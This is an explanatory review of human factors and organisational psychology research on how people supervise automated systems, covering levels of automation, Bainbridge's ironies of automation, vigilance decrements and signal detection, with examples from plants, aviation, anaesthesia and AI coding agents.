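# Work and organisational psychology on human control of automated systems

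## What it means for a person to control an automated system

When a machine takes over part of a job, the employer usually keeps a person to watch it, correct it and step in if it fails. Researchers have studied how well people do this since the 1940s, in cockpits, power stations, factories and hospitals, and now in offices where AI systems write drafts, make decisions and carry out tasks. Most of this research comes from human factors, the study of how people and machines perform together, and from work and organisational psychology, the study of jobs and how they affect the people who do them.

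In a chemical plant, for example, an automatic controller reads the temperature in a reactor and opens or closes a cooling valve to hold it steady. A control-room operator sets the target temperature, watches the trend lines, and switches to manual if the temperature climbs in a way the valve isn't correcting. On most shifts the operator never moves the valve, yet the plant relies on the operator to be in control of the reactor.

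A person controls an automated system by setting goals, monitoring and intervening while the machine does the task, an arrangement engineers call supervisory control. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, developed the idea for remote-controlled vehicles and their mechanical arms. Divers were reaching their depth limits and nobody could yet build a robot that would do the work alone, so the practical course was to let a computer handle short, well-defined parts of the work and leave the rest to someone on the surface. With one such system, an operator could teach the arm to take a nut off a bolt, save the movements as a program, and afterwards press a button and watch the arm repeat them. The operator still planned the work, gave the orders, monitored the arm and took over the controls when something went wrong.

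### Doing, approving and watching

"A human is in control" can describe very different jobs. An operator who opens a valve by hand is doing the task. If the system displays a proposal to open the valve and the valve stays shut until the operator presses a key, the operator is approving the action. If the valve opens automatically and the operator can close it again, the operator is watching with the power to step in.

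Approving an automated system's actions and watching them look the same, since both involve a person at a screen. They differ in what happens when the person does nothing. If the system is about to open a valve, for example, the valve stays shut when the person must approve the action but opens when the person is only watching.

Requiring a person's approval is only as strict as the person's reading of each request. Claude Code is an AI agent that carries out multi-step programming tasks on its own, reading and editing files and running commands on the programmer's computer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the prompts that ask permission for a single action but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Most of the single actions are probably harmless, so the 97% approval rate doesn't prove inattention. A plan also gives a programmer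 more to disagree with than one command does. Still, approving a single action and approving a plan are clearly different kinds of act.

Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which experienced users let the agent run without approving each step, but interrupted it more often during complex work. They had switched from approving the agent's actions to watching them, and it isn't obvious that this reduced their control.

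### Stages and levels

Sheridan and Verplank ranked such arrangements on a scale of ten levels. In the form that later researchers made standard, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The computer gives no help.
2. It offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
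7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its program so determines.
10. It decides and acts without reference to the person.

Approving is level 5. Watching begins at level 6, and from level 8 up the watcher has to go looking for what happened.

However, the scale deals almost entirely with choosing an action and carrying it out, so it is poorly suited to software that filters which alarms reach the operator's screen. Such software chooses no action, but it determines what the operator sees. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore split the machine's work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. At the reactor, these would be reading the sensors, working out that a pump is failing, choosing to shut down, and shutting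 down. Each stage has its own level of authority, so a plant can combine fully automatic diagnosis with an entirely manual response, or the reverse.

The degree of automation rises with the number of stages automated and the system's authority at each stage. A higher degree tends to improve routine work but make failures harder to recover from. The degree only ranks systems, and some can't be ranked against each other, because nobody has a principled way to say whether full authority over diagnosis is more or less automation than slight authority over action.

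Two current systems illustrate the classification. The first is an algorithm for dosing the anaesthetic drug propofol, which its developers tested on data recorded in real operations. HospiMedica's *Advanced AI systems could assist anesthesiologists in operating room* reports that the algorithm's doses mostly matched the anaesthetist's while the patient was anaesthetised. The second is Claude Code in auto mode, which Anthropic made the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026. In this mode, a separate classifier program checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment.

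| Stage | Propofol algorithm | Claude Code in auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Automatic, from patient monitoring data | Automatic: opens files, reads the output of commands |
| Analysing it | Automatic: judges the patient's state against the target | Automatic: works out what the code does and what is wrong |
| Selecting an action | Automatic in mid-operation; the anaesthetist handles the start and the end | Automatic, within the user's request |
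| Carrying it out | Nothing in the tests; about level 7 if connected to a pump | About level 7, unless the classifier blocks the action |

The algorithm's speed matters as much for the anaesthetist's role as its accuracy does. It adjusted the dose as often as every five seconds, while the anaesthetists adjusted it every 20 to 30 minutes. Nobody can individually approve up to 720 adjustments an hour, so unless the hospital slows the algorithm down, it can only have someone watch. Emery Brown, the study's senior author, argues in HealthITAnalytics' *Artificial Intelligence Can Help Free Up Anesthesiologists' Time in OR* that such algorithms allow closer vigilance over the patient. That is a prediction about what people do with the attention that automation frees, and it can't be tested on recorded data.

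Claude Code is harder to place on Sheridan and Verplank's scale because its level depends on the unit of work. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking the user, and drops from about level 7 to level 5. At Adobe, one team's agents build and check web pages in auto mode, and engineers review the finished changes. Each command runs at about level 7, but the change as a whole is at level 5. Both ratings are correct because the scale applies to a single decision, and an agent may make many decisions before a person reviews any of them.

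Partly for that reason, newer schemes for AI agents start from the person's role. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, name five roles: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. (Their "operator" directs all the work and calls on the agent for help, whereas in human factors the term usually covers anyone who runs or supervises an automated system.) They treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, so a very capable agent that has to consult its user before every action has little autonomy. Unlike the ten levels, their scheme also distinguishes users by whether they can take over the agent's work. A collaborator can do so at any moment, while a consultant can pause the agent and request changes but may have no way to take over.

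Companies are starting to use these rankings. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the five roles to sort a firm's own agents by risk, with tighter governance at higher autonomy. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines its own five levels and maps them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten. These uses rely heavily on models whose fit to real work is disputed. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with fellow researcher David Kaber that models built on stages of human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems. Stages and levels describe a machine's authority fairly well, but they are a much weaker guide to what the person working with it will do.

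### Giving each task to whichever does it better

A classification describes a division of labour without saying how to arrive at one. The best-known method for that dates from 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the future of air traffic control. Fitts and nine co-authors drew up eleven comparisons. They judged people better at:

- detecting faint sights and sounds
- perceiving patterns
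- improvising
- storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part
- reasoning inductively
- exercising judgement

Machines, in their view, were better at:

- responding quickly and applying great force smoothly
- repeating routine tasks
- holding information briefly and then erasing it
- computing and reasoning deductively
- doing many things at once

Taken literally, the Fitts list is a procedure. Break the job into functions, and give each one to whichever side does it better.

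The 1951 authors knew that they couldn't foresee what engineers would build, and they noted that nobody had made a machine that could reason inductively. Machine learning does that now. *Intuitive interaction flow* (2024) describes how this static model has gradually given way to dynamic allocation, in which tasks pass between person and machine as conditions change. The list can be updated as machines improve, but the more serious objections would apply even to an up-to-date list.

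In 1963, the researcher Nehemiah Jordan objected to lists that compare what people and machines do well. He argued that to compare a person with a machine at some function, the designer has to describe the function in machine terms. Anyone who can describe it that exactly can, in principle, build a machine to do it. The list then leaves people only the functions that engineers don't yet understand. Fitts had reached much the same conclusion a year earlier, and called the attempt to make such a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

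Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, criticise the assumption that a designer can move a function from a person to a machine and leave everything else unchanged. Lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at" (MABA-MABA) rest on this assumption. In their view, automation changes the work that remains, and people have to adapt their skills and routines to it. A reactor operator who hands over control of a valve also loses a running sense of how the reactor responds, and acquires new work, such as judging whether the controller is reading a faulty sensor. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, had already argued that automation can expand the problems with the human operator instead of eliminating them.

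De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, defend the Fitts list as a good theory of what gets automated, in which machines take the routine work and people keep diagnosis, planning and judgement. They add that critics who talk of partnership between person and machine never tell an engineer whether to automate a given function, which is a fair complaint. They also point out that the 1951 report urged "great caution" in assuming that people can monitor complex machines and take over when these break down, a warning that few people who cite the list seem to have read.

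The Fitts list, however, does not always predict how work is divided in practice. In *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI*, Niehaus, Hartwig and colleagues (2022) analysed a large survey of German workers and found that a substantial part of automation happens at the level of decisions, which people then carry out. The survey concerned technology that gives workers instructions, so it was bound to find some cases of this kind, but they still reverse the division of work that the list predicts.

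### Two questions about the same job

The list compares capacities and leaves out boredom, fatigue and job satisfaction, even though the functions that are not automated make up somebody's working day. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) traces this omission to the origins of the field, which aimed to make people perform as reliably as the machines beside them through training, design and automation.

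Human factors researchers ask whether the person in control of an automated system can detect a failure and correct it. One of their central concepts is situation awareness, which is knowing a system's current state, what that state means and what is likely to happen next. In a typical experiment, researchers make the automation fail while participants supervise a simulated process, then measure how soon the participants notice and how well they recover.

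Work and organisational psychologists study how a job affects a worker's skill, motivation, health and performance. Their corresponding concept of control is job control, the say a worker has over how, when and in what order the work is done. Niehaus and colleagues recount earlier research finding that too little job control can harm all four. This tradition's founding text is a 1951 study by Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth, which gave rise to sociotechnical design, the practice of designing the technology and the jobs around it together.

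A workplace can meet one discipline's standard of control and fail the other's. Suppose a clerk has to approve 400 AI decisions a day at a pace set by the software. The employer has a human check on every decision, but the clerk has almost no job control. This probably weakens the check, because a clerk who can't slow down can't look into a decision that seems wrong.

The second discipline has less to offer on AI so far. Ulfert, Le Blanc and colleagues (2024), in *Are we ahead of the trend or just following?*, concede that their field has rarely taken part in designing workplace technology. Most of its publications on new technologies are theoretical papers, qualitative studies or experiments with written scenarios, partly because researchers have trouble getting access to the organisations that use the systems. They nevertheless expect the older findings to apply to AI with some adaptation,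 and name three things that AI changes. The systems act with more autonomy across more kinds of task. Sometimes even their makers don't fully understand how they reach a result. And some may go on learning in use, so a person can't be sure whether they are still as reliable as they were last month.

The people who control automated systems have changed as well. Janssen, Donker and colleagues (2019), in *History and future of human-automation interaction*, reviewed five decades of articles in one journal and found a growing share of attention going to users with no professional training in the systems they supervise. A programmer, for example, can start supervising an AI agent without any of the preparation that airlines and power companies require of people who operate their systems. For such users, supervision can be regular work. Anthropic reports that people who use Claude Code spend an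 average of 20 hours a week with it, half the hours of a full-time job.

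## What automation leaves for people to do

A programmer who starts supervising an AI agent without preparation is in a position that Bainbridge described in 1983, when the people in it ran chemical plants and power stations. *Ironies of Automation* is a five-page paper with no experiment of its own. It argues that automating most of a job can make the rest harder, above all in the emergencies for which the employer keeps a person at all. The argument runs roughly as follows:

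1. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator the remainder.
2. The remainder is mainly monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.
3. Taking over requires skill, knowledge and an up-to-date picture of the process, and people get all of these from running the process themselves.
4. Monitoring requires long attention to displays on which little happens, and the ability to judge a machine that the company bought because it does better than people.
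5. The operator therefore has a task that only someone already controlling the process could do.

### An arbitrary remainder

Bainbridge described designers who regard the operator as unreliable and would like to do without one. They can't automate every task, so the operator is left with the rest, whether or not those tasks make a sensible job. In a plant where the computer handles normal running and shutdown, for instance, the operator may keep only start-up and emergencies. Nehemiah Jordan had already complained that the Fitts list leaves people the functions engineers don't understand. Bainbridge added that people get worse at those functions once the rest of the job is automated.

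Some of the work left to people is skilled manual work rather than monitoring. Sharples's *Fallibility and Brilliance* describes factories that make mirrored metal products almost entirely by machine but still need an expert to polish the metal by hand. That job can be lonely, and finding a successor is a worry, but the polisher practises every day. Bainbridge's argument applies where people are left to monitor the system and step in when it fails. Generative AI seems to be pushing office work in that direction. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites research in which knowledge workers shift from producing content to checking it.

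### Why taking over is hard

Suppose a reactor operator has to raise the temperature by ten degrees. An experienced operator does this smoothly with very few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots, corrects, and overshoots the other way. Much of the difference is knowing how far to move the control and when, and Bainbridge thought that these refinements of skill suffer most from disuse. An experienced operator who has spent years watching an automatic controller may therefore control the temperature like an inexperienced one.

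Such an operator can no longer predict what an adjustment will do, so has to make it and wait for the reading. If the reading looks odd, it is difficult to tell whether the plant is faulty or the adjustment was wrong. Correcting misjudgements adds to the workload. Something probably is wrong with the plant, since the operator had to take over, so the usual actions may not work. Bainbridge concluded that an operator who takes over needs to be more skilled and less busy than average.

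Diagnosing the fault also takes knowledge, which people retrieve less easily when they rarely use it. They learn it mainly by acting on the process and seeing what happens, so they don't retain it from classroom teaching alone. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations couldn't be expected to have.

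Calling a supervisor doesn't solve the problem if the supervisor is out of practice too. Strauch (2018), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, gives the example of an oil pipeline that burst in Michigan in 2010. Controllers in Edmonton attributed the alarms to a break in the flow caused by the terrain, and did not realise for 17 hours that the pipe had ruptured. They started the pumps twice, which forced more oil out. The supervisors they called in agreed with the wrong diagnosis.

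Even a skilled and knowledgeable operator needs to know what the process is doing now. Bainbridge found that operators keep predictions and plans in mind rather than raw readings, for example that the temperature will soon level off and the pump will then need attention. This picture takes time to build, so manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over at once must act on very little information.

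### Why watching is hard

Drawing on vigilance experiments, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

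Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Strauch describes a Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine while flying from Taipei to San Francisco. The autopilot kept the aircraft on course with larger and larger corrections until it reached its limit and disengaged. The aircraft then went into a spiralling dive, and the pilots recovered control only seconds before it would have hit the sea.

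If engineers can fully specify how to make a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person, weighing more factors by more exact criteria. Even an attentive operator can't check each decision as it happens, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why the operator's judgement should prevail when the two disagree. Bainbridge called this monitoring "an impossible task". That seems too strong for some failures, since an operator who couldn't match the controller's adjustments can still see that a reactor is overheating. It better describes cases where a wrong decision looks acceptable.

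Field research also suggests that monitoring involves more than watching a quiet display. For *Operator monitoring during normal operations* (1997), researchers observed and interviewed 27 operators at two nuclear plants for more than 200 hours. In the same line of research, Mumaw, Roth and colleagues (2000), in *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant than meets the eye*, found that the hard part was picking out the changes that mattered against a noisy background. Operators adapted their displays to reduce meaningless changes and make important ones stand out. Roth's *Finishing the Interface Design* describes this work as closer to problem-solving than to a vigilance task.

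These findings weaken Bainbridge's claim about attention but strengthen the one about skill, because an operator has to understand the plant well to know which changes to ignore. Not all operators stay so active. In 1987 the US nuclear regulator shut down the Peach Bottom power station after learning that control room staff had been sleeping on duty, mostly at night, for at least five months. *Case Study: Nuclear Powerplant Control Room Operators* (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1991) attributes the sleeping to a breakdown in management combined with fatigue and disrupted body clocks, so the case can't show how much the monotony of the work contributed.

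### A boring job with heavy responsibility

Bainbridge mentions an automated plant where the night-shift operators ran the process by hand unless managers were there. Bainbridge doesn't say why, but boredom, pride or a wish to stay in practice could each explain it. Sharples reports something similar on the railways, where operators often override automatic route-setting, partly to get better results and partly because they like to stay "in the loop". If the night-shift operators also wanted to stay in the loop, they had found for themselves a remedy that Bainbridge goes on to suggest, a short period of hands-on control in every shift.

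Bainbridge took the story as a sign that skill gives operators the confidence that they can take over if they must. Without that confidence, the job is very boring but carries great responsibility, and it offers no chance to acquire the abilities needed to handle it.

Skill also gives workers status, inside the plant and outside it. Operators whose work has shrunk to monitoring may insist on high pay as the last symbol of a status that Bainbridge thought the job's content no longer justified. That view is hard to reconcile with the rest of her argument, because if taking over from the automation demands more skill than ordinary operation did, the operators have a good case for their pay.

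### Why reliable systems need more training

An operator who rarely intervenes can stay in practice only by setting aside time to run the system by hand or train on a simulator. Better automation leaves operators with less practice on the job, so Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. The nuclear industry has accepted much of this cost. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, training a control room operator took up to six years, included work on realistic simulators, and continued throughout the operator's career. Other industries have less incentive to train operators, since training brings in no revenue and Strauch sees little economic reason for companies to exceed the regulator's minimum.

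Training is limited because nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault. Written procedures can't cover every case either, so Bainbridge wanted operators to learn general problem-solving strategies. Bainbridge remarked that it is ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence.

### Evidence and conjecture

Bainbridge's premises differ widely in how much evidence the paper offers for them.

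| Claim | Support in the 1983 paper |
|---|---|
| Experienced operators control a process more smoothly than inexperienced ones | Several studies, in a 1974 collection by Edwards and Lees |
| Years of monitoring make an experienced operator inexperienced | None cited |
| Rarely used knowledge is hard to recall | An appeal to forgotten school subjects |
| Operators need time to build a picture of the process | Bainbridge's earlier research; no source for early arrival at shifts |
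| Attention to a quiet display fails after about half an hour | Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments |
| Checking a computer's decisions can cost more than it saves | One study, which its author had presented as a talk |
| Operators have less stress and better health when the process is easy to control | Correlations from a preliminary study |
| Operators value manual control | One unnamed plant |
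| The most reliable systems need the most training | Inference, introduced with "perhaps" |

The most important gap is in the second row. A comparison of experienced and inexperienced operators can't show that experienced operators become like inexperienced ones, because it compares different people. Bainbridge's conclusion was plausible, but showing it would require measuring the same operators before and after a long period of monitoring. The stress study also weakens a simple case for manual work, because it found the benefit whether people or adequate automatic systems kept the process under control.

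Later accidents fit the argument, sometimes closely. Strauch describes a cruise ship whose captain and staff captain had given the automatic steering unsuitable settings and then left the bridge. Alarmed by the ship's turns, the second mate switched to manual steering and put the ship into wider and wider swings, injuring 298 people. Bainbridge had predicted this kind of oscillation. However, nobody had told the second mate about the settings, so lack of information may explain the accident as well as lack of practice. Accident reports also leave out the takeovers that went well. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, found that the ironies persisted across three fields, but acknowledged that published cases can't show how widespread they are.

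Accidents have become rarer. When Bainbridge's paper appeared, two or three major airline accidents a year were not unusual in the United States. Strauch, writing in 2017, identified only one fatal commercial jet accident there since 2009, and attributes the improvement partly to more reliable hardware and software. This is compatible with Bainbridge's argument. Suppose a plant run by hand has 100 emergencies a year and its operators mishandle 5% of them, causing five accidents. If automation reduces the emergencies to five but the operators, now out of practice, mishandle 40%, there are two accidents. The plant is safer even though its operators are eight times as likely to mishandle an emergency.

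### Where the argument does not apply

Bainbridge wrote that the difficulty depends on the process. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system can shut itself down when something goes wrong, without anyone taking over. An aircraft can't simply shut down in flight. Some failures, such as those in certain nuclear reactors, unfold within seconds, too fast for even a well-practised operator to respond. Bainbridge thought the response to these failures must be automatic, and that if engineers can't make it reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

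At the other extreme, a process that can safely run on for several minutes gives the operator time to work out what is happening. Frequent alarms also help, because operators who deal with them all day get plenty of experience controlling the process and thinking about it. The argument therefore applies most strongly to systems that fail rarely, can't simply stop, and leave a person only a short time to act.

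Much AI work doesn't require a quick human response. Lawyers can take their time over a draft contract, for example, because it does no harm while they review it, and Bainbridge thought that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. Her premises about skill and knowledge apply with or without time pressure, though, and they carry over to AI most directly. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, considers Bainbridge's warnings still relevant to AI, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies them to the people who oversee agents.

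### Whether the remedies are ironic too

Erik Hollnagel and Sidney Dekker extend the criticism of automation to the field of human factors itself. In *The ironies of human factors*, they argue that the field's standard remedies (training, procedures, design and automation) all treat variation in how people work as a fault to control. Yet systems keep running largely because people vary what they do when conditions differ from the plan, so a remedy that suppresses this variation can worsen the problem it was meant to solve.

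A procedure describes work as its writer imagined it, so departing from it can be safer than complying in a situation the writer didn't imagine. Design has a similar weakness. When one hospital's anaesthetic teams got a new monitoring system, they had to work through an elaborate set-up before each operation to make the display usable. They came to call the result the "normal" screen.

Their case against training is less convincing. They cite the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had insisted that pilots of earlier 737s needed no further training, and the pilots who crashed didn't know about the software that pushed the nose down. That is evidence that withholding training does harm. This supports their narrower complaint about training that teaches people only what the task requires, but it supports Bainbridge's call for more training at least as well.

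Variation can also do harm, as when the second mate on the cruise ship departed from the automatic course and made matters worse. Hollnagel and Dekker acknowledge that variation has to stay within acceptable limits, but they give no general rule for where those limits lie. They advise finding out from the people who do the work, with questions such as "What is the stupidest thing we're asking you to do?"

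## Watching for rare failures

Bainbridge's claim that nobody can watch a quiet display for more than about half an hour goes back to wartime research on radar. British aircrews on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched their screens for the small blips that meant a German submarine. They were well trained and had strong reasons to stay alert, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. *Vigilance and Target Detection* recounts that the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

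### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth had people watch a six-inch pointer move like a clock hand around a plain white face. The pointer moved the same distance every second but occasionally skipped a step, and participants had to report each skip. Shalev, in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, during which the pointer would make about 1,200 moves.

Detections fell by about 10 percent after the first half-hour of a two-hour session, then declined more slowly. Many later experiments have found this vigilance decrement, which is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of the loss in the first 15. Its size varies. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reproduces curves from three early laboratories, where detections fell from about 85% to 75% in one and from around 70% to just over 50% in the other two.

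Shalev concludes that people cannot sustain performance over long periods. The curves support a weaker conclusion, since even the worst groups caught about half the signals. Whether that is good enough depends on how serious a miss is.

Mackworth also tried several ways to prevent the decline. A half-hour break after the first 30 minutes restored performance fully. Another group did worse overall because they had to listen for a telephone while they watched, but they improved sharply when a caller told them after an hour to try harder. Feedback on performance also helped. Warning people in advance about a danger period, when they should be on high alert and expect more signals, made no difference. Simply telling operators that the next hour matters therefore probably won't help much.

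### Seeing less or flagging less

Signal detection theory separates two possible reasons why someone misses more signals. They may have become worse at telling signals from everything else, or they may tell them apart as well as before but want stronger evidence before reporting one.

Suppose a reviewer is checking documents for errors. Faulty documents look worse to the reviewer on average, but some good documents look worse than some faulty ones. The reviewer sets a threshold and flags any document that looks worse than that.

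Let H be the hit rate, the share of faulty items the reviewer flags, and F the false-alarm rate, the share of good items the reviewer flags. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the standard formulas to checking AI-assisted work:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average faulty item and the average good one. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold. When c is 0, the reviewer misses faulty items at the same rate as they flag good ones. The higher c is, the more reluctant the reviewer is to flag an item.

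A reviewer might at first catch 80% of errors and wrongly flag 5% of good items, but an hour later catch only 70% of errors.

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| Later, if only sensitivity has fallen | 70% | 9.2% | 1.85 | 0.40 |
| Later, if only the criterion has risen | 70% | 2.5% | 2.49 | 0.72 |

The hit rate is the same in both later cases, so an employer who counts only caught errors can't tell them apart. But the remedies probably differ. A reviewer who has lost sensitivity may need rest or a clearer display, while one whose criterion has risen needs a reason to flag more.

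Researchers have argued since 1963 about whether people on a long watch become less able to detect signals or more reluctant to report them. That year Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found greater reluctance, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found a loss of sensitivity, or ability to detect signals. The answer seems to depend partly on the pace and type of task. In Parasuraman's 1979 analysis, sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and the watcher had to compare each one with a remembered standard, whereas reluctance rose in every kind of task. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues, covering 138 experimental conditions, found losses of sensitivity much more widely.

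Some of those losses may be artefacts. A watcher who makes almost no false alarms at the start can hardly make fewer later. If the criterion then rises, only the hits fall, and the formula shows a loss of sensitivity. In 2016 Thomson and colleagues tested this by asking people to watch for the names of four-legged animals. For one group they added names of animals without four legs, to provoke false alarms. Using only the responses to targets and these near-misses, they found that the criterion had risen but sensitivity hadn't changed.

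Klein and Feltmate accept that such artefacts occur, but think it unjustified to dismiss sensitivity loss altogether. They also describe a different cause, in which the watcher stops attending for a while and so makes fewer hits and fewer false alarms. One large data set gave evidence of lost sensitivity, but when researchers allowed for these lapses, the evidence supported lapses instead.

### Exhausted or bored

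Signal detection theory describes the decline without explaining it. In 2008 Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued that vigilance is hard mental work that uses up mental resources faster than people can replenish them. The opposing view is that watching demands too little, so attention drifts to something more interesting.

Several findings favour depletion. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites studies in which more demanding tasks produced a larger decrement, and lack of sleep seemed to make this worse. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* describes research in which accuracy fell further when people also had to hold locations in memory. Practice can remove the decrement, at least when several hundred trials have made detection automatic. People also find vigilance tasks tiring and stressful. *Mapping between cognitive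 theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* points out that the early theories of low arousal couldn't explain this, although later accounts based on mind-wandering can.

Other findings are easier to explain by boredom. People's thoughts wander from the task when their attention fails, and *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* reports that the prospect of money reduces the decline in vigilance. If mental resources had run out, neither money nor a telephone call should help much. A defender of the depletion theory can reply that motivated people use the resources they have left.

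Experiments with complex displays don't fully support either side. When Jerison had people monitor three displays at once, their performance declined from the first signal. Adams and colleagues used 6 to 36 signal sources and found little or no decline over several hours, although people missed many signals throughout.

A compromise, resource-control theory, holds that people keep their mental resources but gradually lose the control needed to direct them at the task. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* reports that vigilance and executive control decline together. This fits the theory, but general tiredness could also cause both declines.

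Changing expectations may be enough to explain much of the rise in the criterion. New participants tend to expect more signals than they get, and they report fewer as they learn the true rate. In 1978 the researcher A. Craig analysed 30 published studies and found strong support for this explanation. If it is right, the laboratory decrement is partly due to newcomers adjusting their expectations. Experienced operators would decline less during a shift because they would already be reluctant to report signals when it began.

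### How far the decrement carries over to real jobs

*Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement* lists air traffic control, nuclear power, security cameras and baggage screening among the kinds of work where researchers have reported a decrement. The radar crews' lapses were also a problem on the job before anyone studied them in a laboratory. The size of the decrement in ordinary work is much less certain.

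Experimenters need enough signals to measure anything, so they present them more often than a reliable system would fail. In a 1977 experiment for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, 48 men watched a simulated display for a highly automated air traffic system and saw ten signals every half-hour for two hours. An operator of a reliable system might wait months for a serious failure. Researchers who want to measure sensitivity also need false alarms, and Klein and Feltmate note that designing tasks to produce them makes the tasks less like the jobs that prompted the research.

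Real operators also do more than wait. The nuclear operators whom Mumaw, Roth and colleagues observed spent their shifts sorting meaningful changes from noise, a very different task from watching a pointer. Monotony may affect them less, but they can still miss a failure when they have to attend to several tasks at once.

### When targets are rare

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even with unlimited time to look. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes this kind of search from the classic vigilance task, in which the signal appears only briefly. A medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on, and so does an AI-written draft, so image search is the closer comparison for much AI oversight.

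Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues established the low prevalence effect in the laboratory. When they cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, misses rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

The same thing happens to experts at work. Breast screening in North America finds only three or four cancers per 1,000 women. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancers stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a single session. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in normal screening than in that session, where cancers were common. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites the study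 for a miss rate as high as 30%. The cancers were the same in both settings, so their difficulty can't explain the gap, but people may also read more carefully in a research session.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more reluctant to report one (by about 1.8 standard deviations), but their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Professionals showed no reliable advantage over novices. The true effect may be smaller, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts and fewer than half of the eligible results had enough data to include.

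People who search for rare targets also stop looking sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes baggage X-ray studies in which these searchers looked at fewer objects and answered "absent" faster.

### What a flag is worth

Return to the reviewer who catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of good items, and suppose there are 10,000 items to read.

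| Share of items with errors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Good items flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 200 | 450 | 64% |
| 1% | 80 | 20 | 495 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 2 | about 500 | 1.6% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, but at an error rate of 0.1% they raise about 63 flags for each error they catch. Somebody has to spend time on each flag, and nearly all of them are mistaken. Most people in that position would start to let doubtful items through.

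That may even be sensible. The best threshold depends on how common errors are and on what each kind of mistake costs. In the standard theory, the reviewer should flag an item when its appearance is more than R times as likely for a faulty item as for a good one, where p is the share of items with errors:

R = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If errors occur in 1% of items and a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, R is 99. A reviewer with the sensitivity in the example should then catch only 27% of errors and wrongly flag 0.1% of good items. Total mistakes fall from 515 to about 83, but missed errors rise from 20 to 73. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, R is 1, and the same reviewer should catch 89% of errors and wrongly flag 11% of good items. More than nine in ten of those flags would be wrong, but raising them would still be the right policy. An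 employer who wants reviewers to flag this many items has to make clear that mistaken flags are acceptable.

How far reviewers shift depends on feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments that told people after every item whether they were right. Without such feedback, people in some classification tasks shifted the other way and counted more items as targets. Since many jobs provide little immediate feedback, the effect may be smaller at work than in the laboratory. But feedback at work can be uneven, because a colleague soon points out a mistaken flag, while a missed error may never be discovered unless the employer planted it.

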